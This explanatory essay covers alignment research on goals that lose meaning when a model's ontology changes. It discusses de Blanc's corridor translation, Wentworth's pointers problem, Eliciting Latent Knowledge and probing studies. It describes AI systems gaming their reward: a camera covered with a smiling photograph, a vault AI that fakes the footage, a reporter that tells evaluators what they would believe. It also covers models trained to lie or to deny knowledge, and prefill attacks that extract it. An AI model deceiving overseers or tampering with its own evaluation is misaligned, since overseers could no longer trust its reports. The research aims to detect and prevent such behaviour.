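# Model splintering, concept extrapolation and goals that survive a change of ontology

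## How a goal loses its meaning when the model behind it changes

Designers have to state an artificial agent's goal in terms that come from a model of the world. A goal about humans, for example, requires a model that includes humans. If the agent later improves or replaces the model, those terms may no longer refer to what the designers meant. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have worked on this problem since about 2011. They have called it ontological crisis, ontology identification and model splintering. One line of proposed remedies is called concept extrapolation.

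A *world model* is an agent's internal account of what exists, how it changes and what the agent will observe. The model's *ontology* is the kinds of things and properties it contains. A *feature* is a variable in the model, such as "human" or "coin". Designers use features to state goals, and the agent uses them to make predictions. A *utility function* gives a number to each state the model can describe, with higher numbers for better states, and the agent picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest numbers. The *referent* of a goal is the thing in the world that its designers mean it to be about. Only the referent is outside the model, so the goal can stop referring to it when the model changes.

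### A temperature goal written in atoms

A simple case comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent knows classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its world model the region contains atoms, each with a position and a velocity, and temperature summarises how fast they move. For a simple gas the relation is

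average kinetic energy per atom = (3/2) × k × T

where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature (Boltzmann's constant). So the utility function can work in two steps. It computes T from the velocities of the atoms, and then returns a number that falls as T moves away from, say, 20 °C.

Now the agent adopts a quantum model because it predicts better. Atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly bounded objects in this model, which may not represent them at all. The utility function still takes a list of atomic velocities as its input, but the new model contains no such list. Nothing in the room has changed, including the warmth of the air, but the agent can no longer compute whether it is doing well.

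An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal is not well defined in its new ontology. De Blanc points out that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan, since planning means comparing outcomes and the agent no longer has a way to compare them.

Quantum physics defines temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, and this agrees with the older definition wherever the older one worked. The new definition is therefore a good translation of the old concept, but the agent's original goal does not include it. The agent needs some reason to prefer it to other functions that fit the old cases equally well.

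Designers could forbid the agent to change its ontology, but this would make the agent weak. A programmer who assigns utilities by hand needs an ontology they understand, which is usually one that people designed. A capable agent goes on to learn a model that nobody designed. The programmer therefore writes the goal in the poorer vocabulary of the original ontology, and the agent later acts on it using the richer vocabulary of the learned model. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, adds that reality looked Newtonian to scientists in earlier centuries. Designers who want a machine to go beyond their own scientific knowledge should not build it on the assumption that present-day physics is correct.

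Another way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's observations, because the set of possible sensor readings stays the same however the agent's model of the world changes. But the agent then has reason to control its readings by whatever means are easiest. In Soares's example, an agent whose reward depends on smiling faces in its video feed puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera.

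An agent that keeps its old ontology despite contrary evidence may keep acting, but on a goal that has lost its meaning. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, imagines an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, which seems like a very precise goal. The agent can consider only universes built from classical atoms. When it meets the evidence for nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation still open to it is that a huge computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. It is hard to predict what it would actually do, because its utility function,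 though unchanged, no longer has anything to do with real diamonds.

### One feature becomes several

When a model changes, an old feature often survives as several features that used to occur together, rather than disappearing as the word "crisis" suggests. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the name *model splintering* to what happens when features that worked in one model no longer have a single clear meaning in the next.

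Temperature can splinter in this way. In ordinary air, every kind of particle has the same temperature, so a coarse model needs only one number. A finer model tracks the electrons separately from the much heavier atoms, and their temperatures can differ. In a lit fluorescent tube, the electrons are at around ten thousand degrees while the gas is only a little warmer than the room. Under the finer model, "Hold this region at 20 °C" could refer to the temperature of the atoms, that of the electrons, or perhaps some average. These interpretations are equivalent in every ordinary room where the designers might have tested their agent.

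Let U be the old utility function and D the set of states that the old model could describe. An extension of U is a function that covers a larger set of states and gives the same values as U on D. The version about atoms and the version about electrons are both extensions of U, so both match everything the designers wrote down.

The old goal doesn't cover the fluorescent tube because U is undefined for a region with two temperatures. The goal is also ambiguous because reasonable extensions of U give the tube different values. It therefore matters which extension the agent adopts. If they all gave the same value, the gap in U would be a small problem, since the agent could adopt any of them.

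That definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable". A rule that sets the target at 20 °C until 2040 and 90 °C afterwards also agrees with every case so far. If rules like that counted, every goal would splinter all the time. A workable definition therefore has to allow only natural extensions, and nobody has an exact account of which extensions are natural.

A finer model does not always cause splintering, and an agent that raised an alarm at every new distinction would get little done. For example, the classical gas laws treat a litre of any gas at standard temperature and pressure as the same situation. A better model distinguishes a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen, because real gases deviate from those laws in different ways. A goal about temperature keeps its meaning in the better model, because nitrogen and oxygen both have a temperature in the old sense.

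Physics can't settle what some splintered goals should now cover. Suppose the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons and discovers carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. Does diamond made from carbon-14 count? Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. If a model treats "person" as a single feature, that feature covers typical people and excludes typical non-people. If the model divides the feature into brain regions and cognitive abilities, a chimpanzee has some of the parts (empathy, means-end reasoning) and lacks others (recursive language). Everyone could agree on those facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of the parts is also deciding how chimpanzees count, perhaps without noticing.

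The two cases call for different treatment. The designers of a diamond-maker could probably settle the question of carbon-14 in a minute if the agent asked them. People asked about chimpanzees would give a range of answers, because human preferences on the matter may not be settled. More feedback can only supply answers that people already have, so how much any technical method can do depends heavily on how often splintered goals raise questions that people have yet to settle.

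### When the world moves and when the model moves

In the temperature case, the agent revised its model of an unchanged room, but a goal can also lose its meaning when the world changes and the agent's model stays the same.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates each new level. The agent receives a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward on every training level, and the agent cannot learn from the reward which goal the designers intended. Training on more levels of the same kind does not help. Researchers call this a *complete spurious correlation*, meaning that two features agree on every training example, so the labels (here, the rewards) do not distinguish between them. When the coin is somewhere else, trained agents tend to run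 to the right and ignore it.

The agent in the altered level has the same features as before, but it is now *out of distribution*, meaning that it faces situations unlike its training data. If it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, the result is *goal misgeneralisation*.

The distinction between a changed world and a changed model matters most for prevention. Developers can prepare for a changed world by varying the training levels, restricting where the agent operates, or adding a detector for unfamiliar surroundings. To prepare for a changed model, they have to intervene in the learning process, for instance by holding fixed the features the goal depends on. Once the goal has lost its meaning, the remedies look much the same in either case. Developers can stop the agent, have it ask someone, or have it act cautiously.

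The causes are hard to separate in practice, because a strange situation often prompts an agent to revise its model. Most neural networks also have a fixed set of variables and learn only by adjusting the numerical weights that connect them, so whether such a network has "changed its ontology" depends partly on how an observer describes it. For present systems, the changed world is the easier cause to demonstrate, since an experimenter can move the coin and watch what the agent does.

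An agent's model of the world could change long before machines discover new physics. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would switch whenever it found a better representation. According to Arbital, an agent will probably discover the most efficient way to represent diamonds well before it discovers anything new about what they are made of. That seems right, although it is based on how a sensible agent would work and nobody has observed it. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a short primer, goes further and claims that agents need to extend what they have learned "basically all the time and everywhere", and that this is why models degrade after deployment. Such degradation is good evidence that the world changes, but weaker evidence about goals, since a system can become less accurate while it remains clear what it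 was supposed to do.

### Where the ideas came from

De Blanc, who gave the temperature example, wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He treated the problem as one of translation between two known ontologies, and tried a method on a toy corridor. MIRI then took up a harder version called *ontology identification*. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how anyone can find a goal's ontology inside a given world model, and which kinds of world model allow this. The world model may be one that a machine has learned, with no label on the part that represents atoms. Soares's fuller treatment, which MIRI announced in *New report* on 22 January 2015, described de Blanc's work as preliminary and the problem as open.

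In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth shifted the discussion from physics to human values. Much of what people care about consists of *latent variables*, which a model infers but never observes directly, such as a friend's happiness. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is how to make an AI's goal refer to these variables when the AI's own model may not contain them.

Armstrong introduced model splintering in the same year and criticised the use of idealised agents. The best known of these is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations. When AIXI passes from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability from some explanations to others. It does that after every observation, so nothing in its calculations shows when a goal written in classical terms needs attention. Armstrong proposed studying the step from one imperfect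 model to the next directly, without going through a perfect one.

That led to *concept extrapolation*, the main focus of Aligned AI, the start-up where Armstrong continued the work. The term means extending a concept or goal defined in a narrow setting to a wider one, in the way the people who defined it intended. When the concept is a value, a preference or a reward function, *Concept Extrapolation* calls this value extrapolation, and counts it as achieved once a reward extends from one context to another. That test is too weak, because "go right" extends easily to new levels, and the hard part is extending a goal as intended.

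The latest name is *value generalisation*, Armstrong's 2026 term for extending human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI has encountered. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026) sets out a programme for a small research team with modest computing resources.

### The order of work

These strands form a sequence of tasks. Designers first have to specify what the goal refers to, such as the warmth of the air rather than the thermometer reading, or the coin rather than the end of the level. When the model changes, someone or something has to translate the goal into the new terms. The translation will have gaps, so the agent must detect situations the goal does not cover. It then has to generate candidate extensions of the goal, such as "get the coin" and "go right", and choose an action while they still conflict. In CoinRun, it might collect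 the coin on its way to the right-hand end, which satisfies both. The last task is to test whether the agent pursued what the goal refers to, which requires placing the coin where an agent going right would miss it.

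## Saying what the goal refers to

A room's warmth is fairly easy to specify, because physicists have a definition of temperature that designers can copy. Nobody has a comparable definition of a friend's happiness. Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values mostly concern things like the friend's happiness, and that this is the main conceptual barrier to alignment. In his view, the difficulty is defining the things people value in terms an AI could use, rather than finding out how much people value them.

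### Valuing what nobody sees

Suppose an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person would much prefer a similar world without it, but the snapshots don't show it, so they rank the two worlds about the same. Occasionally a snapshot includes a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI can fit all these rankings with the rule that people dislike worlds in which mass graves appear in the news. If it acts on that rule, it has reason to keep atrocities out of the news but no reason to prevent them.

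Wentworth explains the failure with an idealised person who reasons perfectly. This person's world model is a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, and they choose the action a that maximises

E[ u(X) | do(a) ]

Here X stands for all the variables in the model, and u is the utility function. The whole expression is the average utility that the model predicts if the person does a. The person observes very few of the variables in X. Their eyes receive light and their ears receive vibrations, and they infer everything else, including trees, cars, atoms and other people's moods. So the inputs to u are mostly latent variables.

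The person also cares about the true values of those variables. The formula contains an expectation because that is all the person can calculate, but they want u itself to be high. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily. A forged letter in the friend's name would raise their estimate of the friend's happiness without making the friend any happier.

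A person can also value variables that they never estimate. Nobody can compute a model of the whole world, so a person works out only the parts that a decision depends on. If u is a sum of terms, u₁(X₁) + … + uₙ(Xₙ), and a choice affects only X₃, then comparing the options requires only u₃. One of the other variables can be the happiness of a stranger in a distant city, which matters to the person even though they have never thought about it. It doesn't affect their choices, which is one reason behaviour is a poor guide to values.

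To help this person, an AI can use either the person's world model or its own better one. The person's model will predict badly wherever it is wrong, and the AI's model may have no variables that match the inputs to u. De Blanc's agent had much the same problem when it moved from classical atoms to quantum physics, but here the two ontologies belong to a person and a machine, and neither is written down.

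The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. It includes saying what "correspond" means. For some concepts the search must fail, since nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost or a perpetual motion machine. The concept of a tree is more promising. Trees share a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about the others, so even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to notice the pattern. (Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" tries to say when two models must share such a variable.)

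People could rank the AI's possible actions instead of snapshots, so that the AI gains nothing by controlling what they see. This would work for the idealised person if their model was accurate and included the AI's actions. But real people can't trace all the consequences of a complicated plan, and their models would often be wrong about the consequences they did trace. Some plans would not fit their models at all. A premodern thinker, for example, would have no variables for describing proposals for genetic engineering.

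### Why a matching variable is not enough

Suppose the AI's model contains a variable that tracks whether a genocide is taking place, which is plausible for a system that has learned from a large amount of human writing. The designers still have to find that variable and work out how the AI encodes it, or find some other way to make the goal depend on it. Until they do, the training signal comes from people's rankings of snapshots, so an AI could represent the genocide accurately and still learn to produce worlds that get high rankings.

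For everyday tasks, describing a goal in English may be enough to specify what it refers to. Present language models usually understand such requests, including much that the speaker leaves out, and people can notice mistakes, such as getting salt when they asked for butter. English descriptions are less adequate for tasks whose results people cannot check. An AI may know exactly what "prevent genocide" means, but if its training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, its understanding of the phrase doesn't change what the reward depends on.

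Specifying a goal is also different from getting a system to adopt it. A person could talk to an alien about human happiness until both are sure they mean the same thing, and the alien might still not care whether humans are happy. The pointers problem would then be solved for happiness, but the problem of motivation would remain. The two problems are harder to separate in systems that learn from examples. The reward in CoinRun did refer to the coin, but on the training levels it specified "go right" equally well.

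### Demski's variations

Wentworth took the problem's name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski separates five problems that readers had treated as one.

- People cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to evaluate their values better than they actually can. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values.
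- Designers cannot write human values out in full. They need a short instruction that leads a system to learn the rest, which he calls a compressed pointer.
- Many different sets of values fit the same data about what people do.
- The AI's ontology may differ from the human one, so that even a perfect description of human values would be in the wrong terms.
- A system that is still learning what people want may gain by changing them, so that their values become easier to satisfy.

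All five matter because of Goodhart's law, the observation that an approximate measure of a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises hard for the measure. Demski reads Wentworth as writing mainly about the mismatch of ontologies, and partly about the problem of amplified values.

His own example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model without a hidden condition may need ten links, one for each pair of symptoms, while a model with one hidden condition needs only five. The second model is shorter and quicker to use, which is probably why brains produce models like it. People adopt the concept of depression for convenience, but they come to care about depression for its own sake and want it gone.

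Now suppose an AI has the detailed model and no variable for depression. It should be able to help more effectively than someone with the cruder model, but what should it aim for? Demski rules out trying to convince people that depression has been cured, and also going back to the cruder model, since this would throw away the knowledge that makes the AI useful. On Wentworth's approach, the AI would look for the most faithful translation between the two ontologies and then pursue the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of acting on the least bad one. The people who want help also have no particular reason to ask for a translation.

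People can ask that the AI's estimates track the truth as people themselves understand it. In their own model, the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is should correlate robustly with how depressed that person actually is. If they asked for a correlation with their own estimate instead, the AI could meet that requirement by fooling them. People already trust experts to track the truth in this sense. A patient can believe that a very good psychiatrist judges the depth of a depression better than the patient does, even if the patient can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. Demski therefore suggests that an AI should maximise human values using models that, "according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well".

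This explains how people could endorse a world model better than their own. It explains less well how they would know when to endorse one, since a persuasive system could win their endorsement without deserving it. Demski answers that people can also look at how designers built the AI and form beliefs about whether it is trying to fool them. That seems right, but the proposal then depends on people being good at inspecting AI systems.

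Demski also reworks an example of Wentworth's about a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The original seems easy to resolve, since if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy. In Demski's harder version, a person and almost everyone they know try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain honesty, diligence and the wrongness of killing relatives in those terms. The person then learns that there are no ghosts. They might keep all of these values and drop only the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts and keep the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might go through their values one at a time and ask which they would have reached anyway and which the belief had distorted.

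A good enough model of this person could predict their reaction, but the person might not trust that reaction. They might want to think it over for a long time, or with help, before anyone treated it as their real view. Few people's values depend so heavily on one belief, and most people who stopped believing in ghosts would still love their children, so a total collapse is unlikely. But that doesn't show which reaction is right for the values that do depend on the belief. As with the moral status of chimpanzees, there may be no settled human preference for an AI to find.

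### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tried to build a pointer into a learned model without first defining the concept it should point to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many actuators, and a camera shows the room. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they would approve of.

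Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. More cameras would help up to a point, but the AI would then be searching for plans that defeated all of them.

However, a predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after a camera has failed must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, a second output branch that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They deliberately limit themselves to questions like this one, where the facts are plain and people know what the words mean. A reporter that always answered honestly would be a working pointer to the diamond, but it would not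 help with ghosts or carbon-14.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple scenarios, where people can tell what happened, and hope it keeps answering honestly in complicated ones. To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human evaluator each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Two quite different reporters would then do well in training.

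One is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. The predictor might record what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while the human model has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching value. The other is the *human simulator*, which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

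Write s for the predictor's internal state and v for the footage and actions. The direct translator computes a function T(s) and the human simulator computes H(v). The training labels come from people who looked at v. In the simple scenarios those people are right, so

T(s) = H(v) = the label

and both reporters have the same training loss. They differ when a plan deceives people. But the people who label such a case have also been deceived, so their label is H(v), and adding the case to the training set would favour the human simulator. Even a few honest mistakes in the simple scenarios would favour it, because it reproduces the mistakes and the translator does not.

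This is a complete spurious correlation between what is true and what people would believe. It is harder to break than the one in CoinRun, where an experimenter can move the coin and still know where it is. In the vault, people cannot label the cases that would separate the two reporters.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues structure their analysis as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for any coherent scenario in which it fails. The builder first tries to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. If the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't think to check. A reporter that copied the observer would then answer wrongly and be penalized. But a reporter could check all hundred, using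 everything that people know, and still miss an attack that relies on physics that people don't know.

So the builder gives people AI assistants that help them learn more science. The breaker answers that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than one that can also explain why. With limited resources, human understanding could stay behind the predictor's. Finally, the builder lets people adopt whichever world model predicts best. But that model may have no variable for "diamond", and people who adopted it would no longer know how to label anything except the footage, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

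The other approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works, since its answers in training are perfect. A penalty on complexity might work when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as fields, then translating "how many people are in the room" means working up through atoms, molecules and solid objects, and for a large enough predictor it may be simpler to simulate a human. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, although Christiano and colleagues consider that objection weaker, because the translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done.

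"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter that waits for the predicted footage. An honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The breaker imagines a robber who first disables the camera and will steal only if nobody can find out. The predictor then computes what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops at the earliest available answer would say that the diamond is safe.

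This doesn't mean that training would find the human simulator in practice. The breaker wins with any possible scenario, however unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works for systems far more capable than people. A method can fail this test and still be useful for years. Researchers can test whether ordinary methods find the truth in actual networks.

### Language models that lie about one thing

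In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give wrong answers, in a controlled way, to questions they can answer correctly. They trained eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training rewarded the correct answer if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and a systematic mistake if the name was Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would reject 36 + 21 = 57 and accept 36 + 21 = 67.

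The researchers then trained linear *probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations inside a model (the numbers that one of its layers produces while processing a prompt) and outputs a score for whether the statement is true. A linear probe computes this score from a weighted sum of the activations. In the main test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The model's answers to Bob's questions are wrong by design, and these questions are harder than any the probes were trained on. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer instead of the truth would therefore match Bob's answers.

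They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then compared each score with a floor, from a probe trained to predict Bob's labels, and a ceiling, from a probe with access to the correct labels in Alice's contexts:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

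The best probe was a logistic regression on pairs of activations, one from the prompt with "true" appended and the other with "false" appended. On the hard questions it scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the average floor of 0.53 and the average ceiling of 0.87. When the questions did not also get harder, the best method recovered 89%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without determining the right answers. They recorded the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new case were from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

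The probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose margin above chance was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on the same kind of questions as the training data. They also tested two methods that need no labels. One of these looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Such a method can in principle use every question, including those that nobody can answer, but when the researchers included all the questions, the share of the gap that this method recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

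Varied wording also lowered recovery. For one model, Mistral 7B, average recovery fell from 63% to 41% when a mixture of ten or more prompt templates replaced a single template. Almost all of the loss came from the methods without labels. The best probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

These results are encouraging, and recovery improved with more capable base models. But the experiment tests an easier choice than the one in the vault. The training with Alice's name had already rewarded the models for working out the truth in human terms, so the probe didn't have to translate between ontologies. The false reading was also "what the model will output" rather than "what a person would believe". A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, so using one works like a severe penalty on complexity. But if the model has already calculated what a person would believe, which would help it predict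 human writing, the probe could read off that belief as easily as the truth.

### Harder and less familiar inputs

Later studies have tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question still works on another, and their results conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained separate probes on a range of tasks and found that they pointed in different directions. When training limited each probe to a few features, the probes mostly used different ones. A mixture of several probes did not generalise reliably either. The study concludes that language models probably represent truth in several task-dependent ways that cannot be reconciled into one.

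*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It trained probes on simple factual statements and then used them to judge answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, these probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is evidence of a representation of truth that carries over from plain facts to exam questions. But the MMLU probes were probably a fairly weak baseline, since probes trained on different data did better on MMLU than they did. Both datasets also test factual knowledge, so this transfer is a smaller step than transfer to, say, arithmetic or a long argument.

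The usual probes may transfer poorly partly because they have only two possible answers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) added statements that belong in neither category, and found that true-or-false probes often classified them as true or false with high confidence. It suggests that these probes follow a stand-in that partly reflects truth and partly reflects spurious correlations. Probes with more than two classes did substantially better. In the case of a vault, a reporter that has no "neither" option will give a confident answer even when the question doesn't fit the situation.

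Unfamiliar wording seems to be a problem in its own right. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measured how well true and false statements remain separable as they become less like the models' training text. It compared three methods on four model families and four datasets. Two methods read activations, and the third asked the model whether the statement was true, with six worked examples in the prompt. Separability got worse as the statements became less familiar. The study attributes this to representations of truth that depend on superficial resemblance to the training text. If so, the readings are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where designers would most want them.

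According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe can fail while the correct answer is still there for a linear probe to find, so a failed reading doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The paper's subtitle uses the term "perfect aliasing", which in signal processing describes two signals that a given set of measurements cannot tell apart. Mallen and colleagues found a milder version of this gap. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the difference between floor and ceiling, compared with 75% for the best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions. Nearly all the information was present, but the second probe had no examples from which to learn which direction to read, and in the vault nobody could supply them.

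Other researchers have tried to extract knowledge that models conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. A larger study by much the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three families of models that act on knowledge they deny having. Models in one family, for example, write replies that fit a female user but say that they do not know the user's gender. The most effective techniques were prefill attacks, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. These attacks need no access to the model's internals. The results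 show that knowledge a model is trained to deny can still be easy to extract, at least when the investigator knows roughly what kind of secret to look for.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to act as the reporter, instead of training a separate decoder to interpret activations. The persona can draw directly on the network's internal states when it reports on them, much as the reporter in the vault shares the predictor's calculations. It has the same difficulty with labels, because a persona that has learned from human judgements could have learned to say what people would judge to be true.

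Another method, *MechELK* (2026), locates the activations that carry a piece of knowledge, tests this by intervening on them, and then amplifies them. It reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. But the experimenters needed to know the right answer to count the model's answer as wrong, so the figure applies to questions that people can already answer.

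## Translating a goal from an old model into a new one

Translation is easier to study when the old and new models are both small enough to write out in full, unlike the world model of the AI that guards the vault. De Blanc worked out a method for that easier case. A programmer writes a utility function for one ontology, and a program translates it into every other ontology the agent might adopt before anyone switches the agent on.

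### A map from new states to old ones

The method applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The probabilities of the new state depend on the action and the previous state, and those of the observation depend only on the new state.

Two kinds of matrix hold all this information. For a model with n states, each action x has an n × n matrix Tˣ, and each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. If there are s possible observations, an s × n matrix A has a column for each state, giving the probability of each observation in that state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions and observations, because these belong to the agent's body.

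The translation is a function φ (phi) that turns new states into old ones. This direction may look backwards, but the utility function U takes old states as its input, so a new state has to become an old one before U can evaluate it. The function is stochastic, which means that it can divide a new state among several old states. If φᵢⱼ is the share of new state j that goes to old state i, then

value of new state j = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ × U(i)

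De Blanc writes this new utility function as U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U".

Any φ would produce a utility function, so the method needs a standard for choosing φ. De Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should just rename the states, and if the models are nearly the same apart from the names, φ should be close to a renaming.

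To make this precise, he adds a second map, from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict the result of action x in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. The matrix for these three steps is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

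De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same. It grows as q gives less probability to things that are likely under p, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences between their columns. The program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

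Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where this one has A₁φ⁻¹. Those products are undefined in his example, because A₀ has three rows and φ⁻¹ has four columns. In words, he compares A₁ with A₀φ and A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹, so the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake.

### The corridor that grew by one cell

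In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U gives 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the rest. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that someone might conceivably prefer the cell one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

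He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total. The search stopped at several different local optima, where no small change helped. In the best of ten runs, φ was as follows.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
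| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new cell divides among the old cells. The new right end corresponds entirely to the old right end, so U∘φ gives 1 to new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else. The translated goal is the one most people would choose.

This goal was fairly easy to translate, because the agent can see the right end. Suppose φ had sent the new right end to old cell 3. In the old model, an agent in cell 3 sees neither end, so the model would give zero probability to seeing the right end, and the divergence would be infinite. The observations therefore determine where φ sends both ends. The cells in between all look the same, so only the way the agent moves among them helps to tell them apart.

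The map also loses information about the middle of the corridor, because the old model has only four states to represent the new model's five cells. If the agent translates a new cell into the old model and back, an end cell returns to itself with probability 1, cells 2 and 4 with probability 0.715, and cell 3 with probability 0.276. De Blanc calls this round trip close to the identity, which seems like an overstatement for cell 3.

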